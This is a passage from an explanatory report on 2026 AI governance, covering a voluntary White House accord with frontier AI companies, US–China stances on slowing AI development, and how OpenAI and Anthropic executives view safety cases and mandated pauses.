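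OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. The year's pauses may have slowed progress, but it was still unusually fast.

#### The Accord and the two governments

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Such a committee might have helped at OpenAI in 2022, when directors didn't know ChatGPT was about to be released. But the Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and auditing a company's controls does not limit how fast it develops AI.

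Trump does not want a slowdown. He rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which could correct some misjudgements but would not slow either country. Amodei thinks a general slowdown or pause with China is unlikely soon, because each side would struggle to verify the other's compliance.

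Altman and Amodei disagree about how much companies can do before governments act. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government help because of competition law. Altman thinks companies can start giving the public more assurance without waiting for an exemption or new legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that a training run will be safe, before any reinforcement learning that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable. Altman accepts that this makes OpenAI slower than it could be.

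None of these measures would ease the fear of a new method or of copying. Only the compulsory wait would ease the pressure for revenue, and only partly. A law that delayed every American developer equally would keep customers from leaving for an American rival with a newer model, but developers would still have to pay for computing power. Anthropic orders most of its capacity at least a year ahead, so it could afford a long slowdown much more easily if the law gave at least a year's notice.
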